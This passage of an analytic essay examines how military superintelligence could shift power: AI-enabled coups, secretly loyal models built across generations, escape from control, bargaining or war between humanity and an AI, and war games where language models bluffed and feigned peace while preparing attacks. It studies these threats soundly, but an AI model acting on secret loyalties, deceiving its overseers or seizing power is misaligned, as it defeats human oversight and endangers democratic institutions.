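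Obeying the law may also be too weak a limit. Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do, and a law-following agent would do anything the law did not forbid. The proposal would offer hardly any protection in a dictatorship, where the ruler can change the law overnight. It would help most in a country whose courts and legislature still worked, though even there a determined government might change the rules.

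The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes it risky for American companies to train models to refuse illegal orders. Such a model would sometimes refuse legal orders by mistake, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* warns contractors that ordinary training and safety guardrails can count as manipulation if they risk disrupting the government's work. The Pentagon might then exclude the model's maker from its supply chain.

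Congress could remove that danger by requiring law-following behaviour in the systems the government buys. Imposing the same rule on every developer would be harder because, as Frazier points out, regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's values raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Even with a rule for government purchases, the armed forces could retrain a system they owned. To prevent this, Congress would have to give someone else custody of the weights and the means of retraining, much as it once gave civilians custody of atomic bombs.

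## What control of such a system would do to power inside a country

If the ministry solved the problem of custody and its system did whatever its lawful commander said, the system would fail the independence test. It could still remove one of the main checks on a government, which is the government's need for people to carry out its orders.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to supply force, officials to run the government and workers to produce what it taxes. Any of them can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and then his deputy did the same. The third official in line obeyed, but the resignations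 caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office ten months later.

Most resistance to orders is quiet. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that if a president ordered mass surveillance on doubtful legal grounds, officials would probably question the order and delay carrying it out.

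Even a small chance of refusal matters when a plan needs many people. Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 people and each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If machines take over the work of 15 of them, only five people have to go along, and the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

Taxpayers restrain a government less directly. Countries that live on oil or minerals often have less accountable governments, because the money doesn't come from citizens. Forethought expects a similar effect if governments can raise enormous sums by taxing AI projects. Workers have also had power because they could stop work together. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research suggesting that manufacturing employment helped democracy along by making mass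 protest more likely and harder to suppress. If machines already did the workers' jobs, a strike would do the government very little harm.

To replace all these people, a ruler would need machines that obey. Davidson writes that a leader might demand "complete obedience". Present systems fall well short of that, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. But a ruler planning something illegal would only need machines that were more dependable than soldiers who might have to shoot at their neighbours.

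### Coups as problems of coordination

The example of the 20 people leaves out that people who receive a dangerous order watch each other before they decide. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), explains coups as coordination problems. Most officers want to avoid fighting other units and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters often try to seize the radio station because they will probably win if they can convince the army that they already have.

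Suppose a colonel values joining a successful coup at 10 and joining a failed one at −40, since that could mean prison or death. Staying out of a successful coup is worth −10 and staying out of a failed one 0. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) and staying out is worth −10*p*. Joining is better when *p* is above two thirds. A colonel who thinks the chances are even will stay out, but will join after hearing a convincing broadcast that the rest of the garrison has joined, even if the broadcast is false.

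Something like the reverse happened in Moscow. On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken power. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced them from the top of a tank outside the Russian parliament, and state television news showed it that evening. Some tank crews changed sides. Officers of the KGB's special forces unit, Alpha, refused to storm the building, and army commanders stalled. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

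The refusals may not fully explain the failure, because accounts differ on whether the plotters ever gave a final order to attack, and they seem to have been reluctant to cause a massacre themselves. Still, they could not take one building even though they commanded the army, the police and the secret service.

One officer's refusal to obey achieves little when the ruler can find someone else to do the job. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced him and sent in other units, and hundreds of people died, perhaps many more. A ruler with a machine force could always find a substitute for anyone who refused.

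However, machines could make one kind of coup harder. If a robot did not care about being on the winning side, hearing on the radio that a coup had succeeded would give it no reason to join. If its builders had trained it to take orders only from lawful authorities, and it could tell who they were, it would keep resisting after human officers had given up. With such a force in Moscow, the danger would have depended on whether the machines obeyed the constitution or the defence minister.

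### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such systems exist, and the report supports its case with scenarios, most of which have no historical precedent. Forethought describes three ways these systems would make a coup easier.

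The simplest route to a coup is through military systems that are openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the builders train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. This scenario is more believable than most because nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive.

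A system could also have a secret loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company might replace the engineers with AI systems and tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would build the one after it in the same way, until secretly loyal systems were designing equipment for the army. These systems would pursue the chief executive's interests flexibly, as a human spy does, unlike a system that only responds to a hidden phrase. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but Forethought accepts that this deception is basic and easy to discover, and takes a great deal of technical work. Automating AI research would remove many of the colleagues who might notice that work.

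The remaining danger is that a few people might have capabilities nobody else has. Forethought estimates that if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. Someone with sole use of that workforce could hack into the army's robots, or design and build a new force in secret. That force may not need to be large. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

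The secret army is the hardest of these to believe in. The designs might take weeks, but the factories would still need land, electricity and materials, and suppliers and neighbours would notice them. Forethought replies that a company with a near monopoly on AI could build its factories openly for civilian robots and convert them later. This would hide the factories' purpose, but only a very inattentive government would fail to inspect them.

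A leader could also concentrate a lot of power without robots. In another of the scenarios, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps its best strategic adviser for personal use. The governing party wins huge election victories, prosecutors pursue selected opponents, and a staged cyberattack serves as the pretext for emergency powers. Elected leaders have dismantled checks on their own power before, with human strategists. AI would mostly give such a leader better advice and more staff, so this route depends less on inventions that may never come.

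A ruler who used AI to seize power might soon lose it to the AI. In a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that somebody attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power, and can't easily use people to keep it under control. A leader who had dismissed everyone capable of disobeying would have nobody left to stop the AI if it had only been pretending to be loyal.

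### What might prevent it

Forethought's proposed safeguards are mostly meant to recreate among machines the divisions that exist among people. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. A different junior officer might control each small group of weapons, or a large group might act only when several officials approved. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to respond to any domestic uprising, and they could refuse, as they did in Moscow.

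Governments should also buy from several suppliers. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of the robots, a secret loyalty planted by one would affect only a quarter of the force. Forethought notes that this protection would disappear if all four used the same AI project to design their machines. A quarter might also be enough for the plotters to succeed if they could keep the rest out of the fight.

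Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Engineers would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that anyone could later check it for alterations. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. The system would also alert outsiders if anyone asked it to help with a coup.

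A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that one person can't remove all of them alone, and that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity turns up. The reply is reasonable for safeguards such as a legislature's right to inspect a project or a term in a supplier's contract. It is less reassuring for a rule built into the model, which an official with access to the weights might train away.

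A court or committee could settle ambiguous orders, and the systems could be trained to accept its rulings. But if the army's machines deferred completely to a supreme court, the judges could stage a coup themselves. Courts don't have that power today because soldiers would ignore judges who suddenly claimed to run the country. No one has yet worked out how to give a machine the judgement to refuse an absurd ruling.

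For these reasons, Forethought is wary of the single national project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Outside auditors would know far less than the project and would have no equally capable rival system to help them. Forethought accepts that one project might be safer in other ways, for instance by ending the race between companies and keeping out foreign spies. It recommends centralising only if that is necessary to reduce other risks, and then with oversight from legislators, courts and ideally allied countries.

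### The official who keeps the machine

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, develops the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the official in charge of training it decides to take power. The president orders the army to seize the data centres, but the system defeats the army. Congress then passes a law requiring DARPA to hand over control, which DARPA ignores. On this argument, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system, because "whoever controls ASI can defeat any opposition".

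The essay describes two possible exceptions. Progress might be slow and control widely shared, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous generation. Or the system might protect democracy and refuse orders that violated people's rights. This would require that its owners be unable to train the refusals away, so they also could not correct a mistake in them. If the system protected today's institutions too rigidly, it might stop people from ever adopting better ones.

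Commenters offered several replies. They matter most if they still hold once the system does the work of the people who might otherwise resist.

A ruler whose machines patrolled the streets and kept the records would need much less cooperation from people than the United States needed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. One commenter observes that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in those wars and still could not establish stable government. It relied on local soldiers, police and officials, and on American voters, who grew tired of the casualties and the expense. In Afghanistan in August 2021, much of the army it had trained stopped fighting, and the government fell within days. Because the ruler would rely on people much less, these wars are weak evidence that the ruler would fail. People could still commit sabotage, and a ruler who wanted their skilled work would still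 have to persuade or frighten them into doing it.

The same commenter recalls that people once expected nuclear weapons to lead inevitably to authoritarian rule. That is a fair warning about confident predictions, but a poor guide to this case, because nuclear weapons never replaced the people a ruler depends on at home. A government can't use a nuclear weapon to collect taxes or arrest a journalist, and it needs loyal crews to use one at all.

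Automation most directly weakens the reply that insiders would defect. The commenter expects the rebellious official's colleagues to leak, sabotage or walk out. On the first day they very likely could, because the data centre would still have human guards, engineers and electricians, and few of them would want to fight the United States Army for their boss. Once machines had taken over those jobs, nobody would be left to defect. The staff would therefore have to act early, perhaps before they had proof of what their boss intended.

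Rival developers offer better protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. If another company had a system nearly as good as DARPA's, the president could use it against DARPA's. The commenter counts dozens of serious developers across rival countries, but foreign ones might see no reason to rescue American democracy. Domestic rivals therefore matter most, and they would help only if they were close behind. If AI systems were improving each other quickly, a rival a year behind might be useless.

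Another commenter points out that data centres rely on their host country for energy and staff. This dependence would still limit an official's power without human soldiers, at least for a while. An official with a brilliant AI adviser but no robots couldn't stop the government from cutting off the electricity. If the system was already running the army's drones or the power grid, the government might not be able to cut it off. The commenter thinks a "god-like" system, with physical resources to match its intelligence, would take 5 to 15 years even on aggressive assumptions, which would give democracies time to adapt.

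The essay does not discuss the period in which a clever machine acquires physical power, and most of the good replies to the essay apply to that period. An isolated laboratory would probably lose a confrontation with the president. The defence ministry imagined earlier would be more dangerous, because it would have deliberately connected its system to the armed forces.

### A state too weak to govern

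A government could also become too weak. Bullock and colleagues use an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. The corridor lies between a despotic Leviathan, a state that nobody can check, and an absent Leviathan, which can't keep order, provide services or protect anyone's rights.

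AI could push a country towards despotism without a coup. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them with some discretion. In 2022, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, although human drivers do this all the time and rarely get a ticket. A government that could watch every junction might enforce every rule to the letter. Bullock and colleagues also expect AI to replace officials who use their own judgement with large centralised systems. They warn that if those systems are controllable and nobody deliberately builds in wider participation, very few people will make the decisions.

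An absent Leviathan would result if private groups adopted AI much faster than the government. People could use AI to build financial arrangements too intricate for the tax office to follow, or to invent identities that passed official checks. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any regulator could monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes the default outcome as slow governments breaking up or retreating to a few core tasks. Bullock's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* warns that governments that adopt AI too slowly let bad actors "run circles around" them, but that adopting it too fast and without safeguards risks AI surveillance.

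A country could have both a military superintelligence and a weak state. Its defence ministry might command an unbeatable force while its tax office, courts and health inspectors worked with software ten years out of date. Citizens would then have little protection from fraud or private power, and no means of resisting the ministry. A ruler who could live on revenue from AI companies might be in no hurry to fix the civilian agencies.

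Forethought wants to share powerful AI widely so that no small group has it to itself, but Bullock and colleagues fear that rapid diffusion could undermine the state. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* also warns that wider distribution would make misuse and misalignment more likely.

Forethought tries to avoid this problem by treating each capability differently. It would usually make strategic advice public, since legislators and opposition parties could use it to defend themselves. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect important computer systems. Few people would have access to tools for designing weapons, and several government bodies would oversee their use. But one general-purpose system could have all three capabilities, so the public version would need restrictions that millions of users couldn't bypass, and the ministry would still have the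 unrestricted version.

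## What it would do to the balance of power between countries

A ministry that kept the unrestricted version for itself would still face other countries, some with nuclear weapons. Fear of those weapons has restrained even the strongest governments since the early Cold War. A superintelligence could weaken this restraint by giving its government a way to disarm its enemies, which would make that government more dangerous. It could also be something that nuclear threats do not deter, and only in that case would the machine itself be a new kind of actor.

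### Whether a lead would defeat nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage even over nuclear-armed rivals, because the holder could destroy their weapons before launch or shoot them down afterward. The holder could also hack into a rival's command system so that launch orders never arrived.

James Fearon argues against all three in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection. He starts with Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade, even for a country with America's enormous lead in warheads,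 tanks and money. Fearon therefore doubts that an AI-driven economic boom would let one nuclear power conquer another. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, in which strength counts for most, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time. Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one weapon survives. Fearon adds that no government could be sure of such percentages, because it could never rehearse the attack. The rival can also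 make the attack harder by using decoys or moving its weapons. He reports a suggestion to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships.

He expects a missile shield to be even harder, since a rival can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that don't travel by missile. Hacking might disable a rival's command system for a while, but the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

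A believer in superintelligence can answer each of these countermeasures by imagining a cleverer machine. Fearon prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, because he has doubts about how to define one. He argues that it could not predict where a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. It also could not predict whether a future war would turn nuclear, because too many small events affect the result. He admits that he has no answer to a machine that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he suspects there would then be bigger worries than nuclear weapons.

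Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses superintelligence altogether, but Fearon is writing about states that use AI against other states, and he says he has no considered view on artificial entities with their own agency. The limits he describes for states are fairly convincing, because they come from missing information, which greater intelligence would not necessarily supply.

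His argument is weaker on timing. Countermeasures help only if the rival has them ready before the leader strikes, and a new class of submarine can take more than a decade to develop. Unless AI had transformed its factories, the leader would also need years to build sensors and interceptors. But it would know when it had started, and the rival might not.

Below the nuclear level, a lead could matter a lot. Fearon thinks better targeting could help a state seize territory that its enemy would not risk nuclear war to defend. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, which gives the United States and China a reason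 to cooperate.

Governments may not share Fearon's confidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Leaders who think their deterrent will soon stop working have a reason to act before it does.

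### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might attack a rival's computers before it finishes building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks already restrains the leading powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state bids for dominance, its rivals would first use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and might bomb its data centres if those failed. Since every state expects this, none should make the attempt. The threat applies before there is a superintelligence that could resist an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to support the arrangement by explaining in advance how they would escalate, letting others see what happens in their data centres, and building those centres far from cities.

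Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and both countries got the bomb. People in power do consider preventive attacks, but these precedents give little reason to think the threat of one would deter a determined rival.

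Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would work, and cite an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a visible intelligence explosion could provoke a similar response.

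A government would find it harder to know when to respond than it does under nuclear deterrence. It knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory, but it would have to guess when a rival's research had become a bid for dominance. It might start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it guessed too early, or find the finished system defending the data centres if it guessed too late.

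A state that expected to win would also have little reason to keep its project easy to attack. Mueller writes that a state could discourage an attack by making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering the rival something for holding back, such as shared technology. Putting likely targets near civilians would make the threat of retaliation more believable, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite. Mueller also thinks some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. Governments might therefore sabotage each other's projects regularly without stopping either one.

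He adds that China might not want to stop an American project. It could let the Americans go first, steal the results and try to use them better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory, but this doubt would reassure them only if they didn't expect a loss of control to harm them too.

### What a race would risk

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race to build it would then be self-defeating, because the race would carry three dangers.

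The first danger is war. A rival that believed superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack. The leading state could hardly hide the project, which would need huge amounts of energy and equipment and many well-known researchers. The rival could copy the work and keep up if its spies could get in, but would otherwise have more reason to use force.

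The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage would probably require the system to improve extremely rapidly, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Competition would push the builders to spend what little time they had on making it more capable. The third danger is that the few people in control of the system could overpower their own government, so a country that won the race as a democracy might not remain one.

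These arguments apply only to someone who expects a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right, a government has much less reason to race and its rival has much less reason to attack. But a government that uses the decisive advantage to justify a race must, to be consistent, take these arguments into account.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice of whether to race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore does better to hold back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better to race whatever its rival did. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* is above one ninth, so a little trust is enough. But this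 threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that were 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above one half.

Trust would be easier to build if each side could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, are much less hopeful about inspecting AI in general. Its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military systems recognisably different, for instance with distinct hardware. Present practice supports their view, since the Pentagon buys models from companies that also sell to everybody else,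 but a guarded national project would be easier to recognise.

It is also unclear whether the two leading countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They report Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have created nearly all the talk about such a race. The US government has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it thought it was in a race. But China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was.

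### How the kind of actor changes the decision to race

A state's best choice depends partly on whether the winner would control what it built. As an invented example, suppose two equally strong states must each decide whether to race. Dominating the other is worth M, being dominated is worth −M, and nothing changes if neither races.

If the system is only a tool, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, the state gets M by racing and 0 by abstaining. If the rival races, racing too gives the state an even chance of M or −M, which averages 0, while abstaining gives it −M for certain.

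Now suppose the system might escape control and become a party in its own right, at a cost of L to both states. The chance of this is 10 per cent if one state races and 40 per cent if both do, because competition makes them careless. A state's average results are now:

| | Rival abstains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 0 | −0.9M − 0.1L |
| State races | 0.9M − 0.1L | −0.4L |

The bottom right entry contains no M because each racer wins equally often when somebody keeps control, so the gains and losses cancel out. Against a racing rival, abstaining is better if

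−0.9M − 0.1L > −0.4L,

which means that 0.3L must be greater than 0.9M, or L greater than 3M. A state that thinks losing control is four times as bad as being dominated should therefore stay out of the race even though its rival is in it. It would be better off dominated by the rival, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, than competing on equal terms with a 40 per cent risk.

One state may still race, because racing against a rival that abstains is attractive until L reaches 9M. When L is between 3M and 9M, each state wants to race only if the other does not. With L at 5M, a lone racer can expect 0.4M and the state that abstains −1.4M, while each can expect −2M if both race. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each state has reason to commit to racing first so that the other backs down, and a rival's promise to abstain makes racing more tempting.

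Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma arises if most of the danger comes from the first project. Suppose one racer created a 30 per cent risk and a second raised it only to 40 per cent. With L still at 5M, each state would abstain if it expected the other to abstain, and race if it expected the other to race, so reassurance would help. The kind of diplomacy that could work therefore depends partly on whether governments should worry more about the technology or about haste.

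A government might also insist that nothing is worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either dominate the United States or lose control of the system. If American leaders think domination by China is as bad as loss of control, they will go ahead. In the example with M and L, a government with that attitude would set L equal to M and always race.

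Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, develop a fuller model, in which each of two states either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its work safe. The states may be unequal, and they may be unsure whether anyone can build a superintelligence. If losing control would do little harm compared with the value of winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If it would do enough harm, both pause. In between, in some cases both would pause if they trusted each other, and in others the leader pauses but the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. When only one state races, the situation resembles the game of chicken, but the model predicts that the weaker state will be the one to race.

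Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. Fearon's argument could therefore slow a race if governments believed it, because a country that still had to fear its rival's nuclear weapons would gain less from winning.

The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of researchers, and nobody has measured the real risk. Roussel's co-authors include Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The paper has not been peer-reviewed. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that this is changing because people increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until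 it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This is only indirect evidence of what defence ministers think.

In 2025 Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published a model for RAND that, according to Roussel and colleagues, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. It includes states' beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive, as well as the returns they earn along the way. The example with M and L leaves out those returns and has only a prize at the end. In practice each new AI model also brings in money and helps the armed forces, so a government might find it hard to stop even if it feared the last step.

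Knowing more about a rival's progress might prevent a mistaken attack but also encourage carelessness about safety. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period will be when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race might reduce miscalculation. But in an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because teams that are close together in the race take fewer safety precautions.

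### Bargaining with the system itself

In all these models, losing control of a superintelligence does a fixed amount of harm. But if an escaped superintelligence were an actor in its own right, governments could threaten it and make it offers, and the harm would depend partly on how it responded.

Nuclear threats might not deter a superintelligence. They deter governments because governments have cities to lose and leaders who want to live. A superintelligence might not care what happened to its builder's cities, and copies abroad could survive an attack on its data centres. It would still have something to lose while it depended on particular power stations and chip factories. But once it had spread widely, or could build its own power stations and factories, it might pass the restraint test even if no state could ever escape nuclear deterrence.

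Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses a bargaining theory of war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to examine how a war between AI and humanity might start. He writes about AGI with roughly human abilities, not superintelligence. The bargaining theory owes much to a 1995 article by Fearon, who asked why rational governments fight at all. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting.

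Suppose people and an AI system dispute something worth 100. Both believe the system has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. The system can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and people can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the system between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as a war would.

Private information can make a deal impossible. If the system knows that it would win 80 per cent of the time, it will refuse anything below 70. If people think it would win only 40 per cent of the time, they expect to get 50 by fighting, so they will not concede more than 50. The system could announce its strength, but a weak system would also claim to be strong. Goldstein thinks such misjudgements are especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems' workings are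 hard to interpret, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts.

The other main problem is that nobody can enforce the system's promises. Suppose the system would win a fight only 30 per cent of the time today but 90 per cent after next year's upgrade, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If people fight now, they can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If they wait, the system can insist on at least 90 − 10 = 80, leaving them at most 20. The system might sincerely promise to ask for less, but after the upgrade it would have a strong incentive to break that promise. People may therefore attack a system that has done nothing wrong. Rivalry between countries makes this worse, because a ministry that refused the upgrade would fall behind its enemy.

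Goldstein also thinks people and AI systems may lack shared focal points, the obvious stopping places that help enemies limit a war. Two armies may both halt at a river without discussing it because each expects the other to, but an AI system might not recognize the river as a stopping place.

The system could also strike first, as in the security dilemma that Rendall and colleagues foresee. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected this possibility. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models it as a game with one peaceful outcome and one violent one. If governments kept threatening to destroy each other's AI projects, they would also teach any system with aims of its own to expect an attack.

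Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely. Better measurement of AI capabilities would reduce misjudgements, and a cap on improvements would prevent sudden shifts in power. Developers could also make AI systems more like people, and governments could let them take part in democratic institutions, which might give both sides more reason to trust a bargain. A defence ministry would probably resist most of these measures. It wants to hide its capabilities from its enemies and improve them as fast as possible, and it would be very unlikely to support letting a weapon vote.

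AI might also make some promises between governments easier to keep. A president who promises to respect a neighbour's borders can later change course. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a country's AI systems should behave. A neighbour might trust this more than a president's promise if it could check that the systems followed the document. It can't yet, because training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour and the technical problems of verification remain unsolved.

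Bargaining is less clearly useful against a system far stronger than everyone else. If the system had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose only 1 of the 100 by fighting, it could insist on 98. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but people would get almost nothing from it. Governments would do better to bargain early, or to act together before the gap became so wide. They would then face the same problem of trust with each other, because the system could offer one of them a separate deal.

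### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The closest experimental evidence on how an AI system would behave as a party to a crisis comes from war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

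One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who liked taking risks. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action that did not have to match it. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

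The models bluffed, signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Even under acute pressure, no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

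Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Deadlines reversed the order of Claude and GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, Claude won every time and GPT-5.2 never did. With a deadline, Claude won 33 per cent of its games and GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

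Judging by its win rates, GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline and eight with one, so a few different results would have changed the findings considerably. Nobody could die, and the models may have treated the exercise as a contest to win, as many human players do. In an earlier study that Payne cites, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. By late 2026 companies had released much more capable models than any in Payne's tournament, and these might behave differently.

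The games are also poor evidence about independence, because Payne assigned the models their countries and roles. They show that present systems can plan and deceive on behalf of whoever they are told to represent, which a tool could do too. The rival government would learn more from how much behaviour varied between models and between scenarios. It would need to know which company's model was advising the ministry, and how that model behaved as a deadline approached. The ministry would need to know this too, because if it had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines, it might have wrongly concluded that the model was cautious.
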